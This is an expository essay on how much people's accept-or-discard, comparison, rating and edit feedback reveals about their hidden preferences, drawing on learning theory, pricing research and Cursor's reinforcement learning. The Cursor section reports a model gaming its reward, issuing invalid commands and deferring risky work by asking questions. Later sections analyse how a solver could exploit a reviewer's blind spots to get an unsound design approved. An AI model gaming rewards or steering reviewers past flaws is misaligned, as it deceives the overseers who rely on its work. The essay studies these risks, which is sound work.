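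A learner also has to estimate β, and overestimating it does more harm than underestimating it. If the engineer accepts a bad bridge by mistake, a learner that assumes the engineer is very consistent will treat the mistake as strong evidence of what the engineer wants and rule out the true priorities. Underestimating β mostly makes the learner more cautious than it needs to be.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this on seven people, who steered through a grid with slippery controls and also compared routes. The participants made nearly perfect comparisons but less accurate demonstrations. Fitting β separately for each form improved what the learner got from demonstrations, and helped even more when the learner could choose which form to request. The study was small, and the researchers had made demonstrating hard on purpose, but it shows that an interface can change which form is most informative.

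### A study with approval as a separate option

Few of these studies include yes-or-no feedback. In *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023), a simulated robot could choose to ask a simulated teacher for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison or yes-or-no approval. The teacher approved any behaviour whose value reached a fixed threshold. The robot had twenty questions to learn four or eight weights, depending on the task.

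When all questions were treated as equally demanding, the robot rarely asked for approval. In three of the four tasks, it asked for one demonstration and then mainly for comparisons. In the fourth, where demonstrations were unavailable, it asked for corrections in its first 14 to 18 questions and then switched to comparisons.

Fitzgerald and colleagues then assigned each form of feedback a penalty of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes or no. The robot then asked for a yes or no more often. It did so at the start of one task, in the middle of another and at intervals throughout a third. On average across the tasks, choosing the form to suit the moment beat both using a single form and the fixed sequence of three demonstrations followed by comparisons. Choosing the form this way helped most when the robot had to ask every question from the same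 starting position, where a second demonstration tends to repeat the first.

Two details of the method probably made approval look less useful than it is. The robot divided the expected information by the logarithm of the cost, so a yes or no had to carry 54% as much information as a demonstration to be worth asking for, although it cost only a quarter as much. The robot also treated a yes as though the teacher had picked that behaviour over all the others, when the teacher had only found it good enough. On the other hand, the teacher never made mistakes, and nobody measured the costs on real people.

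### Six simulated forms in ten tasks

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran a larger comparison with neural networks. They simulated six forms of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two short stretches of behaviour
- demonstrations by a well-trained agent
- corrections, in which that agent did better from the same starting point
- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar situations
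- comparisons of two such groups

Six of the ten tasks involved simulated bodies that walk or swim, one involved a robot arm, and three involved cars in traffic. For each form of feedback on each task, the researchers generated about 10,000 pieces of feedback and trained a network to predict the reward, which is the task's actual score. They then trained a new agent to maximise the predicted reward and measured how much actual reward it earned. They repeated this with five separate datasets.

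Other forms of feedback matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice for training language models, across the tasks. The two kinds of description usually did best, although demonstrations did best in the swimming task. Descriptions were also the most robust when the researchers added noise, while ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the noise stops the network from giving too much weight to pairs that are almost equal.

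Descriptions had an unusual advantage here because each one gave the average true reward of a group of situations, around fifty if every recording ran to full length. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that people would find this average hard to supply. The study also treats 10,000 corrections as taking no more effort than 10,000 ratings, though corrections would take people much more.

Its most surprising result was that how well the predicted rewards agreed with the true reward was only weakly related to how well the final agent performed. In one task with a humanoid body, agents came close to expert level despite poor agreement, while in a task with a four-legged body, agents were mediocre despite good agreement. Combining all six forms of feedback didn't reliably help. It matched the best single form in one task and did no better than the average in another.

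### Three yardsticks

These studies disagree about which form is best partly because they measure different things. One measure is bits per response, which favours demonstrations and edits when the person is careful. Another is bits per minute of the person's time, and the third is how much the learner's objective or resulting behaviour improves.

Time can widen a lead or reverse it. In Shah and colleagues' age task, the error rates imply that a comparison gives about 0.44 bits about which of two people is older, and a pair of scores about 0.34. Comparing is therefore ahead by a factor of 1.3 per pair, but by a factor of 2.9 per minute. (This counts only the order. A score also indicates how large the difference in age is.)

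Footbridges may work the other way, because reading a drawing takes much longer than looking at a photograph. An engineer who reviews forty designs in an eight-hour day spends twelve minutes on each. Suppose nearly all of that is reading, a comparison means reading two drawings, and an edit takes an extra hour. With the amounts of information from earlier sections, the rates are:

| Response | Bits per response | Time | Bits per hour |
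|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, half accepted | 0.28 | 12 min | 1.4 |
| Yes or no, 1% accepted | 0.03 | 12 min | 0.15 |
| Comparison | 0.28 | 24 min | 0.7 |
| Rating, at best | 0.5 | 12 min | 2.5 |
| Edit | 3.1 | 72 min | 2.6 |

An edit carries six times as many bits as a rating but only slightly more per hour. Even that small lead is overstated, because the edit figure assumes an engineer who makes no mistakes, while the others assume errors as large as the spread in value. A yes or no gives more bits per hour than a comparison only if the engineer accepts enough designs, which was also true of bits per drawing. Ghosal and colleagues did not study time or effort, so their ranking applies only to bits per response.

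The third yardstick can move in the opposite direction from the other two. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people who each gave a robot one demonstration and then ten comparisons. One version of the robot could not represent a feature that mattered to the person, and it got worse with more comparisons because it attributed every answer to the two features it could represent. Similarly, a footbridge solver with no score for looks might interpret an engineer's preference for handsome timber bridges as a preference for expensive ones. The answers would still contain information about the engineer, but the solver would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

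Misra and colleagues' experiments with edits showed that the training method also matters. Bits per response depends less on the learner than other measures do, but it still depends on which designs the solver shows and how consistent the engineer is.

### The four responses side by side

The noise figures below come from experiments on people, and the tasks in them were mostly simpler than judging a bridge.

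| Response | Ceiling | Typical noise | Time | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or discard | 1 bit, or 0.08 bits if the engineer accepts 1% | 6% to 17% of answers go against the person's own preferences in simple choices about money | One design to read and one click | Which feature decided the matter, or how far the design was from the bar |
| Comparison | 1 bit | 6% to 40% wrong in Shah and colleagues' five tasks with known answers | Two designs to read, but 27% to 73% of the time for scoring in their seven tasks | Whether either design is good enough, or the weight of any feature on which they are equal |
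| Rating | 3.3 bits on a ten-point scale | 17% to 46% of pairs in the wrong order in the same five tasks | One design to read, plus the effort of settling on a number | Which feature raised or lowered the score, or how strict the person's scale is |
| Edit | About 98 bits for five words in a 200-word text, or 4.3 bits for a choice among twenty features | Unfinished corrections, and changes that anyone would make | Usually the longest; Fitzgerald and colleagues assumed three times the cost of a yes or no | Whether the person would have accepted the original, or how much they care about features they left alone |

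## How accept-or-discard decisions add up

Let w stand for the engineer's hidden priorities and y₁, y₂, …, yₘ for the answers to m designs. The chain rule of information theory splits the information in the whole log into one term per answer:

I(w; y₁, …, yₘ) = I(w; y₁) + I(w; y₂ | y₁) + … + I(w; yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Here, I is mutual information and the vertical bar means "given". Each term is the information an answer adds for an observer who has seen the earlier answers. A yes or no adds at most 1 bit, so m decisions reveal at most m bits.

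A series of accept-or-discard decisions usually reveals less than one bit per decision, because the observer can partly predict later answers from earlier ones. In the bridge example, the engineer's favourite feature is equally likely to be low price, looks, stiffness or a clear river. Suppose the solver shows three designs, each excellent in all but one feature: price in the first, looks in the second and stiffness in the third. The decisions add 0.81, 0.69 and 0.50 bits on average, for a total of 2 bits. That is enough to identify the favourite, so a fourth design would add nothing. A solver can do the same with two designs if the first is poor in two of the four features, which splits the candidates evenly, and the second is poor in one of the two that remain.

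Because the engineer makes mistakes, repeated verdicts on the same truss add some information, but not much. When the engineer's errors are as large as the spread in value and the bar is at the median, one verdict gives 0.28 bits about the truss's value. A second verdict, with a fresh error, adds 0.20. A hundred verdicts give about 2.7 bits, a tenth of the 28 bits they would give if each added as much as the first. After that, the total number of verdicts has to roughly quadruple for each further bit.

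Occasionally an earlier decision makes a later one more informative. In the example where the hidden bar is 5 or 7, the decision on a truss worth 4 or 6 gave 0.31 bits about the truss. If the observer first sees the engineer judge a bridge known to be worth 6, that decision reveals the bar, and the decision on the truss then gives 0.5 bits on average.

### One hidden number

Suppose the engineer accepts any deck at least as wide as some hidden minimum between 2 and 4 metres, and makes no mistakes. The solver proposes 3 metres, then 2.5 or 3.5 depending on the answer, and keeps proposing the midpoint of the remaining range. Each decision halves the range of possible minimums. Twenty decisions shrink it by a factor of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, to about two thousandths of a millimetre.

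These queries are adaptive, since the solver uses the earlier answers to choose each width. If it had to fix all twenty widths in advance, it would do best to space them evenly, dividing the range into 21 intervals of 9.5 centimetres. The answers would then carry 4.4 bits in total instead of 20, because once the engineer has accepted a 3-metre deck, for example, the verdict on every wider deck is already known. With fixed widths, narrowing the range a millionfold would take about a million decisions.

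Adaptive queries keep most of this advantage if the engineer gives the wrong answer at random. The solver can keep a probability for every possible minimum and always propose the median, a method that *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces to work by Horstein on noisy communication. The expected error still falls exponentially. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) gives the cost: finding one position among n takes about

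log₂ n / (1 − H(p))

questions, where p is the chance of a wrong answer. With one answer in five wrong, a millionfold narrowing takes about 72 decisions instead of 20.

That formula assumes that mistakes are equally common at every width. A real engineer is more likely to misjudge a deck whose width is close to the minimum, and a search by halves soon proposes only such decks. Once the remaining range is smaller than the engineer's typical error σ, the answers are close to coin flips, so the solver can only average them, and its error falls as 1/√m. A yes or no has at most 2/π of the Fisher information in a perfect rating, so estimating the minimum to within a hundredth of σ takes at least 15,700 decisions.

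### Learning a buyer's values from purchases and refusals

The footbridge engineer has twenty hidden numbers. Computer scientists study this kind of problem as contextual search, often with a seller in place of the solver. Each product has a list x of d feature scores, and the buyer will pay up to w·x for it, where w is a fixed list of weights hidden from the seller. The seller sets a price and observes only whether the buyer buys. The price corresponds to the acceptance bar, but the seller can see and change it, while a footbridge solver can do neither and can only adjust its designs.

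Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu (2016), in *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making*, count a mistake whenever the seller's guess at a product's value is off by more than ε. The products may arrive in any order, including one that an adversary has picked to cause trouble. Their algorithm makes at most

O(d log(d/ε))

mistakes, however many products arrive. The formula is roughly the cost of d binary searches, and no method can do much better. If every product had only one feature, the seller would face d separate binary searches, which cost on the order of d log(1/(ε√d)) mistakes. With twenty features and ε = 0.01, the two expressions come to about 219 and 90, ignoring constants.

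The algorithm tracks the region of weights that fit the answers so far, and chooses a guess that cuts through the region's centre. Either answer then removes at least 37% of the volume. An older method replaced the region with an ellipsoid after each cut, which restored most of what the cut had removed. With twenty features, each step reduced the volume by only 2.5%.

However, the region's volume can shrink without improving all of the seller's predictions. Suppose the seller knows the weight on cheapness to within 0.01 but the weight on looks only to within 1. Ten more answers about cheapness could shrink the region a thousandfold and leave predictions about looks as poor as before. Lobel and colleagues proved that, for this reason, a seller who always cuts through the centre can make on the order of d² log(1/(ε√d)) mistakes. Their algorithm sets a direction aside once the region is narrow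 enough along it, and measures volume only in the remaining directions.

The bound limits the number of mistakes, but the seller may need many more sales than that to learn all the weights, or may never learn them. From a thousand identical products, the seller learns nothing about features they lack, but doesn't need those weights to price those products. Similarly, a solver that only proposes steel trusses could predict the engineer's verdicts on trusses without knowing anything about the engineer's taste in arches.

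Later work adds up the sizes of the seller's errors instead of counting the large ones, and the total stays finite however many products arrive. Paes Leme and Schneider (2018) first proved this in *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes*, with a bound of order d⁴. Liu, Paes Leme and Schneider (2020) reduced the bound to d log d in *Optimal Contextual Pricing and Extensions*. Cosson, Fusco and colleagues (2026) reduced it to √d in *Contextual Search and Bilateral Trade with a Trace-Square-Root Potential*, which is the best possible when the lists of weights and scores have length at most 1. For twenty features, the three bounds are 160,000, about 60 and about 4.5, again ignoring constants.

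Halving the range of possible values with each offer is a poor strategy for a seller who cares about revenue, because a price slightly too high loses the whole sale, while one slightly too low loses only the difference. Paes Leme and Schneider describe a more cautious search, found by Kleinberg and Leighton, for a single unknown value. If the value lies between a and a + Δ, the seller asks roughly a + Δ². The buyer will probably accept, and the seller loses little. A refusal loses the sale but narrows the range from Δ to Δ², so four refusals in a row narrow it from 1/2 to 1/65,536. The total loss over T sales grows only as log log T. When the value depends on d features, Liu and colleagues achieve a loss of order d log log T + d log d.

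Much like this cautious seller, a solver that tries to get its designs accepted mostly gets predictable answers, which carry little information.

### When answers are wrong or tastes change

One false answer can remove the true weights from the region that the seller is tracking, and no later answer will restore them. Newer methods lower the probability of a set of weights without ever ruling it out. If each answer is wrong with probability p, the best possible total error is of order

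√d / κ², where κ = 1 − 2p

as Sakaue (2026) proved in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*. One wrong answer in five multiplies the total by 2.8, and one in three multiplies it by 9. Liu and colleagues' earlier bound for this case grew as d²⁵.

*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) cites methods that make at most about C + d log(1/ε) mistakes when C answers are corrupt. Each deliberate lie therefore raises that limit by only about one mistake, so an engineer who wanted to stay unpredictable would have to keep lying.

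Changes in a person's preferences do the observer more lasting harm. Feng and Rezaeimoghadam (2026), in *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments*, let the buyer's weights drift by a total distance V over T sales. The seller's total loss is at least of order √(TV), and their algorithm nearly matches this bound for a fixed number of features. With 10,000 sales and V = 1, the average loss given by this bound is about 0.01 per sale. If the weights keep drifting at a steady pace, V grows in proportion to T and the average loss stops falling.

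Random shocks to the buyer's value also slow learning when the seller does not know how they are distributed. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Contextual Pricing under Agnostic Non-Lipschitz Demand*, show that the best achievable loss can then grow as about T^(2/3), or 10,000 over a million sales. They use a more lenient benchmark, a seller who knows the distribution of the shocks but cannot foresee each one.

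### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

One-bit compressed sensing addresses a similar problem in sensor design. A device takes m measurements of an unknown signal, each a weighted sum of the signal's entries, and stores only whether each measurement is above or below a threshold. In the footbridge example, the signal is the list of priorities and each design is a measurement. Baraniuk and colleagues explain that with fixed thresholds, the error in the recovered signal cannot fall faster than about 1/m.

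The reason is a matter of counting. Each design cuts the space of possible priorities in two, with acceptance on one side and a discard on the other. An observer who has all m answers knows which piece contains the engineer's priorities, and no more than that. There are 2ᵐ conceivable patterns of answers, but m flat cuts through a space of d dimensions make far fewer pieces. *One-Bit Phase Retrieval* (2024) uses the limit

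(e·m/d)ᵈ

where e is 2.718. With d = 20, 480 fixed designs make at most 65²⁰ pieces, which is 121 bits, a quarter of what 480 yes-or-no answers could carry. Doubling the number of designs multiplies the number of pieces by 2ᵈ at most, and this is only enough to halve their width in every direction. Hence the error of about 1/m.

An observer would see the same effect with each successive design. As the remaining piece shrinks, the next fixed cut is increasingly likely to miss it, which makes the answer predictable. Baraniuk and colleagues avoid this by taking measurements in batches. They use the first batch to make a rough estimate of the signal, then move the thresholds so that the next batch measures the difference between the signal and that estimate, on half the scale. They repeat this process, and each batch halves the error, so the error falls exponentially with the number of measurements.

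For twenty priorities and an engineer who never makes a mistake, the two limits give these minimum numbers of decisions:

| Precision of each priority | Adaptive designs | Fixed designs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 10 | 67 | 74 |
| 1 part in 100 | 133 | 736 |
| 1 part in 1,000 | 200 | 7,358 |

By this count, whether the solver can choose its designs hardly matters at low precision. But for each further decimal place, an adaptive solver needs about 66 more decisions, while a solver with fixed designs needs ten times as many in total.

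Practical methods can come near the limit for fixed designs. Friedlander, Jeong and colleagues (2020), in *NBIHT*, proved that a fast algorithm achieves an error of about 1/m after m measurements, a rate others had already seen in experiments. Their proof applies only above 24⁴⁸ measurements, a number with 67 digits, and they say they did not try to lower it.

Noise narrows the gap between adaptive and fixed designs. Baraniuk and colleagues' adaptive method tolerates some flipped answers, and its error falls exponentially until it is about as large as the measurement errors. To reduce the error further, an adaptive solver has to average repeated answers, and its error then falls as 1/√m at best. A solver with fixed designs has the same rate if enough of those designs are near the bar and differ from one another. Adaptive designs then improve only the constant, though sometimes by a large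 factor.

### Twenty priorities to one part in a hundred

Fixing one weight to one part in 100 takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, so fixing all twenty takes 133 bits. The earlier figure of 60 bits allowed each weight only eight levels. With errors as large as the spread in value, a well-placed decision carries 0.28 bits, so fixing all the weights takes at least about 480 decisions, or twelve working days at forty designs a day.

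This is a minimum, and it is far too low for an engineer who makes errors of that size. Each answer gives 0.28 bits only while the observer's uncertainty about a design's value is as large as the engineer's errors. As the observer learns more, that uncertainty shrinks while the errors stay the same size, so each answer adds less.

Fisher information gives a more realistic figure. Let every design score +1 or −1 on each feature, and let the solver always manage to place it exactly at the bar. After m decisions, the variance of the estimate of each weight is at least about πσ²/(2m). At the start, twenty equally uncertain weights together produce a variance of σ² in a design's value, so each has a variance of σ²/20. Reducing the standard deviation of every weight to a hundredth of its starting value therefore takes

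m = (π/2) · 20 · 100² ≈ 314,000 decisions

At ten thousand decisions a year, that would take 31 years. Precision of one part in ten takes about 3,100 decisions, or roughly four months. If the engineer's errors were a third as large, both times would be a ninth as long. Precision therefore improves quickly at first and then very slowly, and how soon the decisions become useful depends on how precise a model of the engineer has to be.

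A passive solver, whose designs don't depend on earlier answers, needs even more decisions. Its designs may all be of one type, so that some features never vary, and most may be far from the bar. If the engineer accepts only one in a hundred, a decision carries 0.03 bits at first, and the simple minimum rises from 480 decisions to about 4,400. Keeping a solver passive makes it learn more slowly, but someone who later trains a model on its log can still combine all the answers.

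The minimum number of decisions can fall sharply if the engineer cares about only a few features. If just three of the twenty matter, identifying them takes 10 bits and measuring them takes 20, so the minimum falls from 480 decisions to about 110. Liu and colleagues proved a similar result for contextual search. If only s of the buyer's weights are nonzero, the total error is of order s², apart from logarithmic factors, however many features the products have.

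The other is prior knowledge of similar people. If an observer has accurate records of a thousand engineers and knows that a new engineer shares the priorities of one of them, identifying which one takes only 10 bits, or about 36 decisions. Real people never match exactly, but partial resemblance also helps. When the seller starts with a probability distribution over the buyer's weights, Cosson and colleagues bound the total error by a constant times the sum of the standard deviations along the distribution's principal directions. With twenty directions and a standard deviation of 0.2 in each, the sum is 4. If data from earlier customers has reduced fifteen of those standard deviations to 0.02, the sum is 1.3.

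### Accepts and rejects at Cursor

The programming tool Cursor has collected decisions like these on a very large scale. According to Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build by December 2026. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next change to the code and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, and describe how Cursor trained it on what users accept and reject.

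The training uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns a higher reward. In the simplified version that they give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best if it stays silent whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on whether the model could jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

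The method needs fresh data because its formula is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model. So Cursor releases a version to users, collects their responses, updates the model and starts again. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor handles 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours, but many of them produce no suggestion and so no decision.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. Nearly all the improvement in the acceptance rate came from leaving out suggestions users would have rejected.

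To do this, the model had to get better at predicting approval. Jackson and colleagues presume that it has formed an internal estimate of the chance of acceptance, or at least of whether that chance exceeds 25%. This estimate came from accept-or-discard decisions in a highly technical domain, without anyone building it in. It is a human model, though a narrow one, by the definition that Kumar and Garrabrant's argument relies on.

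Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Cursor published on 26 March 2026. In each cycle of about five hours, Cursor turns billions of tokens from users' sessions into rewards, updates the model, and checks the new version on test tasks before release. In a live comparison, the code Composer wrote stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

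These gains are small for so much data, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say the signal is noisy and needs large batches. Composer also earned reward without doing better work. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, and Composer learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail. At another stage, it learned to put off risky changes by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases.

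Neither post describes a separate model for each user. Cursor pools the responses, so the model mainly learns what programmers in general accept in a given situation. A suggestion may still seem tailored to one person because the model receives that person's code with every request, and the code reveals a good deal about their habits before they have accepted or rejected anything. Other products have used individual decisions more directly. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, had a filter that determined whether to show a suggestion, and one of the filter's eleven inputs was whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion.

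The chain rule also separates what a system learns from the crowd from what it learns from one person:

I(w; everyone's decisions) = I(w; other people's decisions) + I(w; own decisions | other people's decisions)

Suppose footbridge engineers are so alike that records of thousands of them reduce the uncertainty about a new one from 60 bits to 10. The system then has 50 of the 60 bits before the new engineer sees any designs, so counting only that engineer's own decisions would miss most of what the system can predict about them.

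Jackson, Trapani and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, trained on their employees' responses. When the group is smaller, a larger share of what the model learns is about each person in it.

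## Whether few bits mean little effect

A log of accept-or-discard decisions could hold few bits and still have a large effect if those bits were enough to change what a solver does. The most reassuring result is that, with k yes-or-no answers, a solver can make any given outcome at most 2ᵏ times as likely as it could have without them.

Suppose a solver with no answers from the engineer has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unsound bridge that passes review. Ten answers can multiply that limit by up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises it to about one in a thousand. Twenty answers can multiply it by up to 1,048,576, which raises it above 100%, so the limit no longer rules anything out.

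### Guessing the answers

The proof compares the solver with a blind copy that never sees the answers.

1. Let q be the chance that the solver brings about the outcome when it sees all k answers.
2. The blind copy tosses a coin k times and uses the results in place of the answers.
3. Whatever the engineer's answers would be, all k tosses match them with probability 1/2ᵏ.
4. When they match, the copy does exactly what the solver would have done, so it succeeds with probability q.
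5. The copy's overall chance is therefore at least q/2ᵏ, which means that q is at most 2ᵏ times the copy's chance.

The argument still holds if the solver chooses each design based on earlier answers, because the copy can choose its designs based on its earlier guesses. It also applies to any outcome, good or bad, and to any solver, however capable.

But the limit loosens quickly. An engineer who reviews 40 designs a day gives 20 answers by the middle of the first day. By the evening the factor is about a trillion, so the limit no longer rules out even an outcome with a one-in-a-trillion blind chance. Random mistakes tighten the limit a little. If one answer in five is wrong, any particular entry in the log has a probability of at most 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss, so each answer multiplies the chance by at most 1.6 instead of 2. Twenty answers then raise a one-in-a-million chance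 to at most 1.2%, and after 30 the limit no longer restricts it.

The copy also lacks only the engineer's answers. It keeps its training, its data about the site and any information it already has about people. A solver that can already predict fairly well what engineers overlook may have a blind chance of one in ten, and then after four answers the limit no longer restricts it.

### Reusing a test set

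Statisticians use the same arithmetic to protect test sets, which are data that the builders of a predictor keep out of its design and use only to check it. If the builders check one version after another on the same test set and adjust each time, later versions begin to fit chance patterns in that data. An engineer's review can become less reliable in the same way, as later designs begin to fit the engineer's blind spots.

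Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proved a limit on this damage. Suppose the test data would mislead any analysis chosen in advance with probability at most β. If the analyst first sees k yes-or-no answers about the data, the probability rises to at most

2ᵏ · β

Each pattern of answers leads to at most one next analysis, so there are at most 2ᵏ possible next analyses. The chance that at least one of them would give a misleading result on the data is at most the sum of their separate chances.

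With a large test set, β is so small that the limit stays low even after dozens of answers. With 10,000 examples, the measured accuracy of a predictor chosen in advance has less than a 3 in 100 trillion chance of being wrong by four percentage points or more. After 40 yes-or-no answers, the probability of such an error is still below 3%, but at 46 answers the limit no longer guarantees anything. Doubling the number of examples roughly doubles the number of answers the test set can give before this happens.

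Dwork and colleagues also simulated an analyst who ignores such limits. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a randomly assigned label, so no predictor's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst kept the attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined the best 500. The predictor scored over 63% on the test set and 50% on fresh data. The analyst had consulted the test set about all 10,000 attributes, far more often than the guarantee allows.

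They then put an algorithm between the analyst and the test set. If the test result was close to the training result, the algorithm reported only that they were close. Otherwise it returned the test result with random noise added. The analyst no longer got the false 63%, and still found a good predictor in a second experiment, where twenty attributes really were related to the label.

Statisticians can calculate β and make it smaller by collecting more data. An engineer's review has no equivalent of the 10,000 examples, and nobody has a formula for the chance that a solver with no feedback would get an unsound bridge past a particular engineer.

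### Average bits are not enough

The 0.28 bits per decision from earlier sections cannot serve as the k in this limit, because it is an average, and Dwork and colleagues point out that a small average does not guarantee that unlikely events stay unlikely.

Suppose that one log in twenty reveals a 20-bit access code and the rest reveal nothing. The average is one bit per log, but someone who reads one log has about a one-in-twenty chance of entering the right code, compared with one in a million without it. If only two different logs were possible, the chance would be at most two in a million. The maximum chance depends on the number of possible logs, and the average is a poor guide to that number.

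Rare acceptances reduce the number of possible logs if someone enforces a cap on them. Dwork and colleagues describe a scheme that stops answering after it has given a fixed number of one kind of answer. If an engineer reviews up to 400 designs but stops after the fourth acceptance, there are about 1.06 billion possible logs, or about 30 bits, compared with 400 bits if there is no cap. An outcome with a one-in-a-trillion chance without the answers could then rise to at most about one in a thousand.

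### A leaderboard that mostly stays silent

Machine learning competitions often face this problem. A public leaderboard scores entrants' predictions against hidden labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to climb the leaderboard without learning anything about the task.

1. Submit many lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score better than chance.
3. For each item, submit the label that most of the kept lists give.

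Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance would predict, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With k submissions and n hidden labels, the final score beats chance by an amount of order √(k/n). By a rough calculation, 400 random lists and 4,000 hidden labels give a score of about 57%, where random guessing would give 50%. The method needs only one bit from each submission, whether it scored above or below half. A footbridge solver could likewise propose random designs, keep the features common among the accepted ones, and raise its acceptance rate without any theory of engineers.

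Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the old score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.1, an entrant can improve only about ten times. Recording when each improvement came and what the new score was takes a total of about 180 bits for a thousand submissions and 300 for a million, according to their formula. The largest possible error grows with the cube root of log k, where k is the number of submissions, compared with √k on an ordinary leaderboard.

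Withholding this feedback did honest entrants very little harm. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, the rankings hardly changed. But *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 follow-up, found that the hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, because the Ladder runs separately for each account.

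When several engineers in an office review the same solver, capping each engineer's answers does not cap the total. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) describes the same problem.

### A short password and a million bits

All these results limit how much more likely an outcome becomes, but not how large it is. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) takes up a question about the size of outcomes from the researcher John Wentworth, who asked how much more control over the world a system can gain from each bit it observes.

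Control can also be counted in bits, one for each yes-or-no feature of the outcome that the system can choose. Suppose a lamp has two switches and is on when they are in different positions. Someone who can move one switch but cannot see the other has no control over whether the lamp is on. Seeing the other switch supplies one bit of information and gives one bit of control, but the ratio may not be one to one in other cases.

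One counterexample to the guess is a channel that transmits a million-bit message only if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password. A sender who doesn't know the password gets through about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, an average of less than a billionth of a bit per attempt, whereas a sender who has seen it transmits all million bits. Observing 50 bits has therefore added a million bits of control. A longer message would have added more, so the answer to Wentworth's question is, as dr s puts it, "arbitrarily many".

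A single bit can have a large effect. Suppose a channel carries messages of about a million bits but accepts only even numbers on some days and only odd numbers on others, and a sender who picks the wrong kind transmits nothing. Without a hint, half the messages fail. One bit about the day's rule lets nearly every message through, which adds about half a million bits per message on average.

This is consistent with the 2ᵏ limit, because the password raises the chance of getting through from 1 in 2⁵⁰ to certainty, which is the largest increase that 50 bits allow. The example proves only that a small amount of information can have an effect of any size.

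A fair reply is that the password works only because somebody has already built the channel, connected it to something important and made it respond to one string of 50 bits. The sender also has to know what the channel is for and how to use it. Most of the million bits of control come from this arrangement, and the password only gives access to them. A 50-bit string chosen at random from the world, such as the pattern of cracks in a pavement, would give its observer almost no control over anything.

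The reply doesn't set a strict limit, though, because a lock can have a very short description. "If the password is right, copy the message" is one rule, no matter how long the message is. People also build many locks. An engineer's approval is one, since a single click may release a year's construction budget. If a solver already had ten ways of presenting a drawing, and one of them reliably made this engineer overlook a weak joint, the solver would need only 3.3 bits to identify it.

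### One bit per attempt

Developers face a practical version of the same question when they train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming tasks. The model writes a long solution and then receives a reward, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Researchers call each attempt an episode.

*LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and Thinking Machines published in September 2025, estimates that the usual reinforcement learning methods, known as policy gradients, learn about one bit per episode. These methods make the model more likely to repeat attempts that scored well. Each update multiplies the direction that would make an attempt more likely by a number that depends on the reward. The model can compute the direction without any reward, so an update cannot carry more information about the task than the number does.

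In one of the lab's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, the training run supplied at most 320,000 bits. The lab therefore expected that a very small change to the model could hold what it learned. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest standard addition has 3 million. Training only that addition worked as well as training the whole model.

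Schulman and the lab say that one bit is an upper limit, and that a model that never succeeds gets no information from its rewards. They add that methods that also train the model to predict its surroundings might extract much more from an episode.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord compared how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning supply per token. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and each token supplies at most about 16 bits at the start and perhaps 3 later on. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a reward, which supplies at most one bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. On long tasks for AI agents, where an attempt may take a million tokens, the figure is below a millionth of a bit per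 token. The reward supplies a full bit only when the model succeeds about half the time, as the entropy curve shows.

Ord's best guess was that reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks it is trained on, but adds less breadth than pretraining. Ord also warned against relying too much on the number of bits, because the value of information depends on what it is about. For example, the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board takes many bits to record but is of little use.

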